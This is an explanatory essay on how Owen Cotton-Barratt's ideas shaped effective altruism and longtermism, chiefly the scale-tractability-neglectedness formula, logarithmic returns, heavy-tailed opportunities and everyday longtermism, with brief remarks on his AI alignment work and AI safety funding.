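# Owen Cotton-Barratt's influence on longtermist thinking

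## Who Owen Cotton-Barratt is and how his influence can be traced

Owen Cotton-Barratt is a mathematician by training who researches how to choose between ways of doing good when the results are very uncertain. He spent much of his career at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that worked on the long-run prospects of civilisation until it closed in 2024. Several ideas that he coined, refined or passed on circulate in effective altruism and longtermism, two overlapping schools of thought about how to help others.

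Effective altruism is a movement and research programme that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. For example, a donor choosing between health charities would start by asking how many people each could help with the same sum. Longtermism is the view that the very long-term effects of our actions should weigh heavily in what we decide today. A government burying nuclear waste has to consider such effects on a small scale, because people might dig the waste up thousands of years from now. Much longtermist work concerns existential risk, which is the chance of an event that ends humanity or destroys most of the value its future could hold, such as a pandemic that killed everyone or a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

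Two more ideas come from economics and decision theory. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a one in a hundred chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of 50 lives, more than a project certain to save 40. Marginal value is the good that a little more money or work would do on a problem, given what people already put into it. In *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) gives the example of books on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), where the first matters much more than the 101st.

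### From group theory to AI

Cotton-Barratt wrote his doctoral thesis at Oxford on geometric group theory, a field between algebra and topology. He explained why he left the field in *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an episode of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Around the time he was finishing the thesis, he began talking to people at the Future of Humanity Institute and realized he had been picking topics because they fascinated him. Since he could get interested in plenty of things, he thought he might as well use some of that freedom to pick questions whose answers mattered.

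Effective Altruism's short biography, *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, also lists a research fellowship at the University of Southampton and a period as director of research at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement. In September 2016 he held the director's post and one at the institute at the same time, according to *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016), a profile from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Holding both posts put him close to the research and to the people most likely to use it. The profile also records a recommended grant of $119,670 for a project on which kinds of AI safety work to do first.

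He also presented his ideas in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The headline came from his proposal that laboratories working on dangerous viruses should carry insurance against accidents. The page Wiblin and Harris published with the interview also links to six of his papers and talks, including pieces on diminishing returns and on projects of uncertain difficulty, so listeners who came for the discussion of viruses could also find his work on methods.

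By then he was also recruiting for the Research Scholars Programme, which he started and ran at the institute. In *AMA*, a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Cotton-Barratt (2020) described the programme as two years of space for junior researchers to explore or to go deep into something. He said he had moved towards mentoring partly by choice, because his earlier mentoring seemed to have paid off and the research community was short of it. He wanted more people who are decent at working out what to do among innumerable possibilities, and saw research as only one use for them. He also thought that a mentor in this field needs to pass on intuitions about what is worth working on. This is a real channel of influence but hard to document, because a scholar who absorbs a sense of what matters over two years of conversation has nothing in particular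 to cite.

He now works mostly on AI. *Truthful AI*, a 2021 report he wrote with Owain Evans and several others while at the institute, proposed standards to keep AI systems from stating falsehoods. Forethought, a research group that studies how to handle very fast AI progress, describes him as a research consultant on its page *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, which lists nine papers between March 2025 and April 2026, all co-authored. *AI for Civilizational Sanity*, a Forethought podcast episode from April 2026, introduced him as a consultant working with the Future of Life Institute.

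Most of these papers are based on the bet that AI can help people think and cooperate well enough to cope with AI. According to the summary of their March 2025 paper in Forethought's *Our research*, Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob claim that humanity is not prepared for what is coming and argue for speeding up the development of AI tools that could help, including tools for improving human judgement and helping people coordinate. Later papers sketch particular products. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), written with three colleagues, covers personal assistants that would help people act in line with their long-term values, automated forecasting, and technology for faster negotiation among large groups.

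His article of 4 November 2026 in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, is about using AI for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want from them. He divides this work into running experiments, improving the theory of what to aim for and how to measure it, and making particular systems more aligned. He expects the experiments to be automated without special effort, because they need nearly the same skills as AI research in general. Theory is harder to automate because nothing gives a quick, checkable signal of progress, but he thinks anyone who automated it well would have nearly solved the whole problem. He guesses that most of the danger of losing control comes late and that a direct push to automate theory might work, but he is unsure enough of both to recommend putting some effort into all three kinds of work. The article is typical of his method, which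 is to take a loosely used phrase, divide it into parts and ask what follows for each.

### Where the five ideas first appeared

Five of his earlier ideas matter most for longtermist thinking. They came out over about six years, in quite different kinds of publication.

- Existential hope, the counterpart of existential risk, comes from a 2015 technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute that he wrote with the philosopher Toby Ord.
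- The formula for comparing problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness took its best-known form in *Prospecting for Gold*, the 2016 talk, which he gave alone. His papers on research problems of unknown difficulty, from 2014 onwards, prepared the ground.
- The claim that opportunities to do good are heavy-tailed, so that a few of them hold a large part of the total value, opens the same talk. The statistical idea is much older than he is.
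- Defence in depth against extinction is the subject of a 2020 article in the journal *Global Policy*, with Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg.
- Everyday longtermism, which applies concern for the far future to ordinary decisions, began as a post of his own on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021.

The way an idea is published affects how easily its influence can be traced. Academics routinely cite journal articles, and citation indexes count those citations. People who pick up a way of thinking from a conference talk mostly start using it without citing the talk. A citation count would therefore favour the article on extinction over the talk, regardless of how much each influenced people's thinking.

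### "Prospecting for Gold" and its audience

Cotton-Barratt gave the talk in November 2016 as a keynote at EAGxOxford, a conference for people interested in effective altruism. In the talk, gold stands for whatever the listener values, whether that is less suffering or a better chance that humanity reaches the stars. The metaphor let him discuss tools for finding value without first settling what is valuable. It also suited an audience that wanted to do good but disagreed about where to start.

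Cotton-Barratt presented little in the talk as new. He told the audience that the concept of diminishing returns comes from economics, and that he was simply importing some such ideas and had modified others a little. He also discussed the order in which technologies arrive, using the example of miners who get dynamite before the drill and blow up gold that nobody can ever recover. He credited the underlying argument to philosophers like Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute. He illustrated comparative advantage, another textbook idea, with Harry Potter and his friends. Hermione is better than the others at every task but still leaves the potions to Harry, because nobody else is any good at the research (Cotton-Barratt, 2016).

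The Effective Altruism Forum later included a transcript of the talk in a reading sequence, where newcomers encounter it. Volunteers, who called the talk popular, rewrote the transcript for the sequence because they found the existing versions hard to follow and wanted something shorter and cleaner.

The rewriting very nearly changed the argument. To get his formula for comparing problems, Cotton-Barratt multiplies and divides one quantity by the same terms, so that they cancel. The volunteers' draft had him say that this step is justifiable only if the terms cancel, and promise to argue that they do. Cotton-Barratt, who happened to be reading the comments under the transcript, objected there that the cancelling is "mathematically trivial" and that he needed to defend a different claim, that the separate pieces are easier to understand or estimate than the whole. The editors restored his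 version. The episode is a small example of how an idea can change as students pass it on.

Another reader, reviewing the piece some time later, called it a nice visual introduction to some economics and to the theory of choosing between causes. They also thought it tried to do a lot and so lacked the single clear point of the most compelling pieces, and they suggested splitting it into sections that people could refer to as each concept came up. This seems a fair criticism of an essay, though the breadth probably helps discussion groups, since one text supplies half a dozen topics. It also makes influence harder to trace, because "I learned a lot from *Prospecting for Gold*" could refer to any of those topics.

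### What he told his questioners in 2020

Cotton-Barratt's fullest account of his own contribution, in the 2020 question session, is modest. He wrote that his contributions had often involved "clarifying or helping build more coherent versions of ideas/plans/questions". Asked what his mathematical background was good for, he put framing first, by which he meant looking at something in different ways until he finds the one that makes it easiest to understand. He could not tell whether mathematics had taught him this or whether the same trait had helped him with both mathematics and framing.

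Misha Yagudin, one of the questioners, had reached a similar view. Yagudin suggested that *Prospecting for Gold* had an impact because it promoted "a certain established way of thinking" within the movement, roughly introductory economics plus the existing habit of comparing problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Yagudin added that the talk had given local groups an excellent discussion topic, perhaps unintentionally, and apologised in advance for oversimplifying. On this reading, Cotton-Barratt was a very good teacher of ideas that others had worked out. This fits what he told the Oxford audience, but it leaves out the exact definitions, which he cared enough about to correct in the comments.

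Another reader asked which of his research had been most valuable. Cotton-Barratt answered that value of this kind is hard to estimate even in retrospect, and then named some candidates:

- One was the argument that people today should give outsized attention to risks that might arrive unexpectedly soon, since nobody later will have the chance to deal with them. It had not seemed unusually important when he made it. Within a few months he saw "some people changing behaviour in light of the point", and he revised his opinion upwards.
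- Another was the principle of assuming logarithmic returns, where each doubling of total effort brings the same amount of progress, for problems whose difficulty nobody knows. He had found it useful in his own thinking, and had seen some others get value from it. But the value he expected had not really appeared, and he conceded that the logarithm is an obvious enough choice that perhaps he had added little.
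- He put *Prospecting for Gold* in a third group, together with a piece on the value of movement growth, as work that spread ideas more than it discovered them. Quite a few people had told him that they got something out of one or both, but he found it extremely hard to say what would have happened without them.

Cotton-Barratt's ranking of his own work is weak evidence, even though it is unflattering, but the distinctions he draws are useful. He separates people telling him that a talk helped them from people acting differently, and he changed his mind because of the second kind of evidence.

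### Four signs of influence

Four kinds of evidence can show the influence of Cotton-Barratt's ideas. The first is explicit credit, when a person or organisation names him as the source. The second is citation, when a published work refers to one of his. The third is adopted wording, when others use his terms or definitions, with or without his name. The fourth is a changed decision or budget, when somebody funds, studies or does something different because of the idea. This last kind matters most for a movement that exists to redirect money and careers, but it is also the hardest to establish.

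Credit, citations and shared wording can all be present even if Cotton-Barratt didn't change what anyone thought or did. A grantmaker may credit a formula that it adopted to explain a ranking it had already reached by other means. Academics cite papers as background, and sometimes to reject them. Two writers may use the same wording because both took it from an earlier source. For example, Cotton-Barratt prefers "uncrowdedness" to "neglectedness", which he finds ambiguous because some people use it to mean that an area deserves more resources. An organisation that ranks problems by "neglectedness" may well have got the word from somebody else, while the use of "uncrowdedness" would be fairly distinctive evidence that it drew on his work. Even then, it might have chosen the same problems if it had used the other word.

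To show that an argument changed someone's decision, we need to know what they would have done otherwise. Good evidence would be a dated statement in which they describe their earlier plan and the argument that changed their mind, followed by money or time going somewhere new. Cotton-Barratt's remark about people changing their behaviour is about the right kind of evidence, but he gave no names or sums, so nobody else can check it.

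He faced the same difficulty with the Research Scholars Programme, where he had better tools. The programme asked scholars what they would probably have done without it, and compared them with people who had narrowly missed joining. He could imagine it failing because the scholars did fairly good work but would, on average, have done more elsewhere. The numbers were small, and he had no plans to publish the results because he was concerned about the scholars' privacy. The influence of a talk or a definition is harder to trace, because there is no record of people who narrowly missed hearing it to use as a comparison group.

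The evidence can also understate his influence. A scholar who changes topic after a conversation with him, or a donor who half remembers his talk about gold, may act on one of his ideas without mentioning him. A lack of mentions is therefore weak evidence that an idea had no influence, especially if he spread it by speaking or mentoring.

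## Comparing problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness

Charities and donors were comparing problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability before Cotton-Barratt wrote about these factors. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and 80,000 Hours both asked how large a problem is, how little attention it gets and how easily more work would make progress on it. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) traces the approach to a 2014 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, about choosing between areas of US policy.

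At that stage the framework was a checklist. A donor might decide that malaria was a bigger problem than river blindness but also got more money, and could not tell from the checklist which difference mattered more. Tractability was the vaguest item, because nobody had a unit for it.

### A formula for the value of extra work

In *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt turned the checklist into an equation. Let V be the value that work on a problem produces, X the percentage of the problem solved and W the total work done. A donor wants to know dV/dW, the value that a little more work would add. In the notation of MacAskill and colleagues, which differs slightly from the talk's, he rewrote it like this:

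dV/dW = (dV/dX) × (dX / (dW/W)) × (1/W)

- dV/dX is scale, the good done by solving a further one percent of the problem.
- dX / (dW/W) is tractability, the share of the problem solved by a given proportional increase in work.
- 1/W is neglectedness, which falls as the total work rises.

Dividing by dW/W is the same as multiplying by W/dW. The two Ws therefore cancel, as do the two dXs, and only dV/dW remains.

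Suppose funders have already spent $10m on a disease, and spending 1% more would solve 0.2% of the problem. If solving a further 1% of the problem would save 1,000 years of healthy life, the extra $100,000 would save 200 years, at $500 each. If funders had already spent $100m and the other assumptions were the same, spending 1% more would cost $1m and still save 200 years, at $5,000 each.

Cotton-Barratt is often right that the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Health statistics give a rough idea of scale, published budgets give a rough idea of W, and specialists can at least guess what their field would do with twice the money.

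Since the factors multiply, a very low score on one of them can rule a problem out. Cotton-Barratt wouldn't spend an hour helping a bee, even if it were easy and nobody else was doing it, because so little is at stake. He also wouldn't work on perpetual motion machines, because they seem impossible, even though they would be wonderful and almost nobody is building them.

He also concluded, more controversially, that climate change might not be a high priority for his audience because it already gets so much attention. He expected this to sound wrong because of the word "priority". Climate change can deserve an enormous share of the world's money and still be a poor choice for the next donor, if others already provide most of that share. He made an exception for anyone with a much better approach than the usual ones.

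### Problems of unknown difficulty

Two years before the talk, in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt had considered the harder case of problems whose cost is difficult to estimate. We can estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop fairly well, but we may not know the cost of developing nuclear fusion or proving a mathematical conjecture to within a factor of ten.

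He assumed that work on each such problem brings no success until the total reaches a threshold, and then it solves the whole problem. Since nobody knows where the threshold is, he suggested treating it as log-uniform, so that every doubling of the total within some plausible range is equally likely to contain it. He admitted that this is never exactly true, but thought it would rarely be off by much more than a factor of two in the middle of the range.

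For example, suppose funders have spent $10m without success, and the amount needed is log-uniform between $10m and $1bn. The chance that extra money solves the problem is the logarithm of the proportional increase in spending, divided by the logarithm of the whole range:

- The next $1m adds ln(1.1)/ln(100), or about 2%.
- A doubling, which costs $10m, adds ln(2)/ln(100), or about 15%.

A further doubling, from $20m to $40m, covers another 15% of the original range but costs twice as much. This is the pattern of logarithmic returns. (If the first $20m has already failed, the next doubling has a slightly better chance, about 18%, because the failure rules out the lower amounts.)

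Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, then added the benefits. Somebody will probably solve a solvable research problem eventually, so he counted the benefit of extra work as getting the solution sooner. In the simplest version, the value of an extra dollar is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the total spent so far and k depends on how likely success is. B corresponds to scale, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. He hadn't set out to reproduce these three factors, and took the match as some evidence that they were sound. The evidence is fairly weak, because the 1/z comes from assuming near-total ignorance about the problem's difficulty.

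As an illustration, Cotton-Barratt guessed that the world spends $5bn a year on fusion, that success would be worth $1,000bn a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time cumulative spending reaches 100 times the total so far. With these guesses, his formula gives a return of about $22 per dollar. He concluded only that the world might be underinvesting in fusion and that a more careful calculation could be worthwhile.

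The estimated return depends little on the guess about difficulty. If the range extended to 10,000 times past spending instead of 100, the return would only halve, because it is inversely proportional to the logarithm of that multiple. Cotton-Barratt inferred that tractability may matter less than scale and neglectedness, if a solution is possible and might be easy.

He extended the argument from single problems to whole fields. If a field contains many problems, with difficulties spread evenly across several powers of ten and benefits unrelated to difficulty, and people solve the easiest ones first, then each doubling of effort yields about the same benefit. The actual returns to work on the field are then roughly logarithmic, whereas for a single problem only the expected returns are.

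Cotton-Barratt also tested the idea of logarithmic returns on invented fields in a spreadsheet. He gave one field 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and assumed that researchers worked on all of them at once. Logarithmic returns predict that doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the value of further work, but the value fell only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He warned that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) draws its real cases from drug approvals, the history of research and experience curves, which track how costs fall as an industry gains practice.

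### How 80,000 Hours used the formula

In *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) listed one of the first applications of his methods, a study by Max Dalton on the value of research into neglected diseases. The study suggested that well-targeted research could do more good per dollar than the best direct health programmes then available to donors.

The clearest case of adoption is 80,000 Hours' (2017) announcement of a new way to score problems. It had been rating "solvability", its word for tractability, by qualitative judgement. It would now ask what percentage of a problem would be solved by doubling resources, which it said made the model "mathematically clean". In the same announcement, it thanked Cotton-Barratt in particular for his work, which is good evidence of his influence.

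The credit has become less specific since then. 80,000 Hours' current technical article, *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, credits the framework to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, and says unnamed staff at the Future of Humanity Institute helped to develop it. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, part of 80,000 Hours' current career guide, instead names a different Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute, as the partner. It mentions Cotton-Barratt only in a note, which calls logarithmic returns the most plausible pattern and then cites his 2014 work on research. The guide still uses his definition, however, and has readers ask how much of a problem a doubling of investment would solve.

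80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores. It treats a gap of four points between two problems as fairly convincing and a gap of three or less as a close call. Some gaps imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, which 80,000 Hours doesn't believe.

### AI risk and the scores

AI risk ranks near the top of 80,000 Hours' list, probably much more because of how the organisation scores scale than because of the formula. The 2017 notice lists several changes of method but doesn't report that they moved any problem up or down. 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist view, and gives a one percent reduction in the risk of extinction the same score as ending extreme poverty. Anyone who accepts that equivalence, and thinks AI could plausibly end humanity, will rank AI risk high under almost any definition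 of tractability. 80,000 Hours also says it weighs other evidence alongside the scores before it decides.

Neglectedness used to be a strong additional argument for AI safety, but it is weaker now. The Forum post *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?* estimates that in 2022 about $300m a year went to AI safety and roughly $1bn to preventing biological catastrophes. That gives AI safety a lead of about one point on 80,000 Hours' scale, which is small enough that the comparison is still close. The number of people working full time on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. If spending grew at the same rate, it reached around $800m, and most of the lead over biosecurity has gone unless biosecurity spending grew too. By the formula, the next dollar for AI safety would then do a little over a third as much good as in 2022, if scale and tractability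 have stayed the same.

AI safety in 2026 is still neglected compared with global health, which gets around $300bn a year. Compared with biosecurity, the case for AI safety now depends on scale and tractability. By the post's reasoning, someone who thinks AI safety is ten times better than biosecurity on those two factors combined should prefer AI safety until its funding reaches about $10bn a year.

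### Is neglectedness a good guide?

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum have argued that the movement relies far too much on neglectedness. They point out that whether returns diminish is an empirical question, so a definition shouldn't assume it. Newcomers to a field do less good than their predecessors only if the predecessors took the best opportunities, and often they didn't. One critic looked through a list of 76 British animal charities and found four that seemed to focus on factory farming. Early work can also make later work more valuable, for example when trials show which treatments are worth funding. The critics particularly objected to people dismissing climate change just because it wasn't neglected. They thought even a brief look at what a climate charity would do with the money should count for more.

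Defenders reply that returns can diminish even if people choose badly, because charities that pick projects at random will still use up some of the best ones. This is true but matters only to newcomers who can choose better than chance. 80,000 Hours concedes part of the critics' point, since it counts neglectedness in a problem's favour only when others have bad reasons for ignoring it. The critics seem right that a large budget is a poor reason to dismiss a field without looking, though comparing budgets is a reasonable way to decide where to look first.

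Another objection is that the formula is redundant. To score tractability as Cotton-Barratt defines it, we have to know how much of the problem extra work would solve. If we know that, we can directly work out what an extra dollar achieves, without splitting the answer into three factors. For example, 80,000 Hours estimates that the cheapest programmes today, such as malaria medicines, save a life for around $3,000. A donor who trusts that figure doesn't need to add up what everyone else spends on malaria.

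The usual reply is Cotton-Barratt's own argument for splitting the total into factors. Few people could say what $1,000 would achieve in AI safety research, but a specialist might be able to guess what doubling the field would achieve. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because 80,000 Hours also recommends estimating cost-effectiveness directly where the data exist. The formula is for the remaining cases, which include most of those that longtermists care about.

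### When a best guess misleads

A third criticism concerns problems that bring benefits only once they are fully solved. Suppose the best guess is that a solution needs $100m, other funders will spend $90m, and a new group can add $20m. The group's money appears to decide whether the problem is solved. But if the amount needed is log-uniform between $10m and $1bn, the extra money raises the chance of success by only ln(110/90)/ln(100), or about 4 percentage points. The group's work may still be worth doing, but people who say that a final push will solve a problem are often overconfident.

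Multiplying averages can also mislead. A box might hold one of two puzzles, with equal probability. One pays $1,000 and has a one in a thousand chance of being solved, while the other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. Multiplying the average prize by the average chance of success gives about $250, but the box's expected value is only about $1. Multiplying average estimates of scale, tractability and neglectedness causes the same error if a problem matters most in the cases where it is hardest to solve.

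Cotton-Barratt's model avoids the first mistake because it derives the 4% figure from a range of difficulties. It also reduces the error when people do know the difficulty, because he values extra work for bringing a solution forward, which is useful even if others would eventually have found it. The puzzle example is harder to answer, because anyone who multiplies three separate averages is assuming that the factors are independent, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

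### Easiness and leverage

MacAskill and colleagues call Cotton-Barratt's definitions "perfectly sensible" but think they fit some problems badly. When people clear a huge pile of rubbish, for example, every hour of work might remove the same amount. Doubling the work done so far then clears twice as much after 200 hours as after 100. Tractability by Cotton-Barratt's definition therefore rises as more people join in, even though the job hasn't become any easier. Neglectedness falls at the same rate, so the product is still correct, but neither number means much by itself.

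They suggest a different split, into easiness and leverage. Easiness is the average progress per unit of work over the whole problem. Leverage is the progress from the next unit divided by that average. If solving a problem takes $1bn, the average $10m solves 1% of it. If the next $10m would solve 5%, leverage is five. For the rubbish pile, leverage is always one, so it gives no reason to prefer a neglected pile to a crowded one.

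This is a better description of problems like the rubbish pile. However, calculating easiness requires knowing the total work a solution takes, and nobody knows this for fusion or a mathematical conjecture. Cotton-Barratt's version needs only a guess about the next doubling, which is probably why it remains the more practical of the two for research.

### How much problems differ in tractability

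Thomas Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that, if returns are logarithmic, the tractability of most problems worth considering lies within a hundredfold range. Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, for the same chance. Kwa thinks nearly everything that is possible at all is more tractable than that, even a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and important problems that easy are rare.

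Kwa's argument develops Cotton-Barratt's earlier remark that tractability may matter less than the other factors. If it is right, a problem 300 times larger than another, and equally neglected, will usually be the better one to work on. But the argument assumes that returns are roughly logarithmic, that the problem is solvable in principle, and that somebody has a plan for tackling it. Teleportation, for example, doesn't meet the third condition and may not meet the second.

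Commenters on the post added cases where the assumption fails. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising spending from $1m to $2m would have achieved almost nothing, because making and distributing billions of doses costs far more, whereas raising it from $100bn to $200bn could have made a real difference. Another commenter had looked into adaptation to extreme heat and couldn't find any organisation to fund. Such problems can be neglected because there is no good way yet to spend money on them.

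This dispute is mostly about whether returns are close enough to logarithmic for neglectedness to be informative. If they are, a dollar does about ten times as much good on a problem with a tenth of the funding, other things being equal. If returns are closer to linear, how much others have spent hardly matters. If money does little below some minimum, the most neglected problems may be the worst choices.

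The evidence so far mostly shows that returns diminish, which is a weaker claim than that they are logarithmic. 80,000 Hours cites work by four economists who found that new ideas are getting harder to find in fields from crop yields to computer chips, but says the exact shape of the returns curve is harder to know. Kwa points to mathematics, where researchers resolve a roughly constant share of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially. That fits logarithmic returns, but mathematics may be unusual.

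Better evidence would be long records of spending and progress in many fields, which would show whether each doubling of spending brings roughly the same gain. For single problems, researchers would need to know the total effort spent on a large sample, including problems that people gave up on, since successes alone would make problems look easier than they were. Global health would be a good place to start. By 80,000 Hours' figures, wider vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s could have saved a life for about $300 in today's money, a tenth of what the cheapest programmes cost now. If returns are logarithmic, total spending on such programmes should have grown about tenfold since then. A much smaller increase would mean that returns diminish faster than the formula's users usually assume.

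## Exceptional opportunities and everyday conduct

Comparing problems carefully is worthwhile only if they differ a lot. Cotton-Barratt thinks they differ enormously, and that a few outstanding opportunities account for much of the good anyone could do. He also thinks longtermists should care about everyday conduct, such as how they run a team or talk to their dinner guests. These two ideas seem hard to reconcile at first, because everyday activities are rarely outstanding opportunities.

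### How a few opportunities can hold most of the value

In *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt used sampling to explain heavy tails. Measuring five people gives a decent estimate of average height, but digging in five random places gives a very poor estimate of how much gold is in the ground. All five holes will most likely be empty, and if one hits a seam, the estimate will be far too high. Solar power is more like height, since the number of panels matters more than exactly where they stand.

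Cotton-Barratt concluded that trying lots of projects and keeping the best won't reliably find the rare outstanding ones, because nobody can try enough projects or measure the results well enough. He also pointed out that learning that a project is at the 90th percentile can be bad news, because it rules out the 99th, where most of the value is.

His main evidence came from DCP2, a large comparison of health programmes in developing countries. He presented the programmes in groups, each about ten times as cost-effective as the one before, with the best group about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. Some of this range is probably error, because underestimating a programme's costs moves it towards the top. The worst group is also an odd benchmark, since few careful donors would have chosen it.

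Toby Ord had already used these data in a paper published three years before Cotton-Barratt's talk. Ord calculated that if donors funded all the programmes equally, the top 20% would produce 80% of the benefits. *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'*, a reading list, includes Ord's paper and a dissenting essay by Brian Tomasik, who argues that charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness.

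The top 1%'s share of the total depends on how spread out the values are. If the values are lognormal, meaning that their natural logarithms follow a bell curve, with standard deviation σ, then the top 1% account for Φ(σ − 2.33) of the total. Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x.

| σ | Share held by the top 1% | 99th percentile compared with the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1% | 1.3 times |
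| 1 | about 9% | 10 times |
| 2 | about 37% | 105 times |
| 3 | about 75% | 1,070 times |

All four rows are lognormal, so a donor learns very little from the label "heavy-tailed" without a number. If the health data are lognormal, Ord's 80/20 split implies a σ of about 1.7, and the top 1% of programmes hold about a quarter of the total. That is a strong reason to choose carefully, but the distribution isn't extreme enough for Cotton-Barratt's remark about the 90th percentile, which he said applied only to fairly extreme distributions. A lognormal distribution's 90th percentile falls below its average only when σ is above 2.56, and the top 1% then hold about 60% of the total.

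He also had a theoretical reason to expect the value of projects to vary widely. A project's value is roughly the product of the effectiveness of its area, its intervention and its team. If these three factors are independent and each is lognormal with a σ of 1, their product has a σ of about 1.7, and the top 1% of projects account for 28% of the total value, compared with 9% if only one factor varied. A donor who finds a promising intervention with a mediocre team might therefore do better to look for another team, or to improve this one.

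Multiplying factors that hardly vary doesn't produce heavy tails. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum multiplied two traits that each varied about as much as IQ scores, and found that the top 1% held only 1.6% of the total.

### The tail of harm

In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the usual reasons for expecting a few projects to do enormous good are also reasons for expecting a few to do enormous harm. For example, somebody who takes on an important goal may deter a more competent person who would otherwise have noticed the need. If so, the harm is about as large as the success would have been.

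It follows that we can't judge a type of project by its best examples. Food aid, for example, could do harm overall even if almost every project helped, if the exceptions were bad enough. Preventing such a disaster would itself be one of the outstanding opportunities. A commenter on the Forum suggested that the leading AI companies were an example, since they grew partly out of concern about AI safety. Another replied that the same people might otherwise have worked at Google or Meta, with less of a safety culture.

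Because the product of positive numbers is never negative, the argument from multiplication supports a tail of harmful outcomes only if one of the factors can be negative, for instance when an intervention backfires. In that case, an important area and a capable team make the damage worse. This seems plausible enough that anyone looking for the best opportunities should also consider what would happen if their work did harm instead of good.

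### Whether anyone can pick the best in advance

Heavy tails are useful to a donor only if the donor can recognise the best opportunities beforehand. *How much does performance differ between people?*, by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, reviewed the evidence about people rather than projects. Daniel did most of his work on the paper as a member of Cotton-Barratt's Research Scholars Programme, and he and Todd thanked Cotton-Barratt for comments on drafts.

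They found that past results are much more heavy-tailed in some fields than in others. The top 0.5% of companies funded by Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, account for more than two thirds of the market value of all the companies it has funded. The top 1% of cooks and mail carriers account for 3% to 3.7% of the output.

However, past results can mislead. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) gives the example of a lottery, where the results are extremely unequal although every ticket had the same chance. If luck produces the extremes, predictions for different people will differ much less than their results. The best evidence that prediction works comes from science, where past citations predict future ones, and from mathematics, where scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success.

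Critics on the Forum objected that citations and sales exaggerate differences in ability. The most successful authors stay on the bestseller list 25 times longer than the median bestselling author, but they may be only slightly better writers in a market where readers buy what others are buying. One critic doubted that funders should pay much more for the top scientist, since the next-best scientist does nearly as good work, which the top scientist can use. Daniel replied that people who want to benefit the world should care about results, whatever causes them. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the point about the next-best scientist, whose contribution may show up in someone else's citations.

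Another commenter cited data from a Canadian programme that rated inventions. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. This is good evidence that experts can identify hopeless projects. But because the data record only whether each invention succeeded, they don't show that experts can tell a decent invention from one that is a thousand times better.

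The review left Daniel and Todd a little less confident that predicted performance is often very heavy-tailed, though they still guess that it is in complex work whose output can grow without much limit. Newer research still looks mainly at past results. In *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis analyse the victories of fighter pilots, the grants of American scientists and the medals of Olympic swimmers and fencers, contests that are not much like choosing a charity. They say heavy-tailed success is common in human competition, but that it is unclear when this reflects runaway dominance and when it reflects a fair chance for skill to build up.

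Fewer than 1% of donors gave half of the money in recorded donations at Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income. This is the closest thing to direct evidence about altruism in the reading list. It shows that giving is heavy-tailed, but the good that each dollar does could be distributed quite differently.

### Longtermism in ordinary decisions

Cotton-Barratt came to the subject of everyday conduct by asking what longtermists should do. In *Blueprints (& lenses) for longtermist decision-making* (2020), he proposed the word "blueprint" for a set of principles for deciding between actions. In his 2021 post, he looked for a blueprint that would work in everyday situations.

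In the post, Cotton-Barratt assumed that an action's indirect effects over 50 years or more matter more, in expectation, than its directly observable effects. He told a commenter that this doesn't require an astronomically large future. Since nobody can work out the indirect effects of each choice, he suggested aiming at a proxy, an easier target that tends to bring about good results. His favourite was better decision-making, with more weight on more important decisions.

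In one of his examples, Clara manages a team in the tech industry and encourages it to do things properly instead of chasing short-term results. In another, Elmo gives dinner parties where he asks his guests how the world may change over the coming decades, and politely challenges whatever doesn't make sense to him.

Cotton-Barratt gave three main reasons for looking into such cases:

- Strong longtermists say that long-term effects should settle every decision, but for most decisions nobody knows what this means.
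- People take up a philosophy more readily if they can practise it and see others doing so. He thought longtermism might have tens of millions of supporters within a few decades, most of whom would need something to do.
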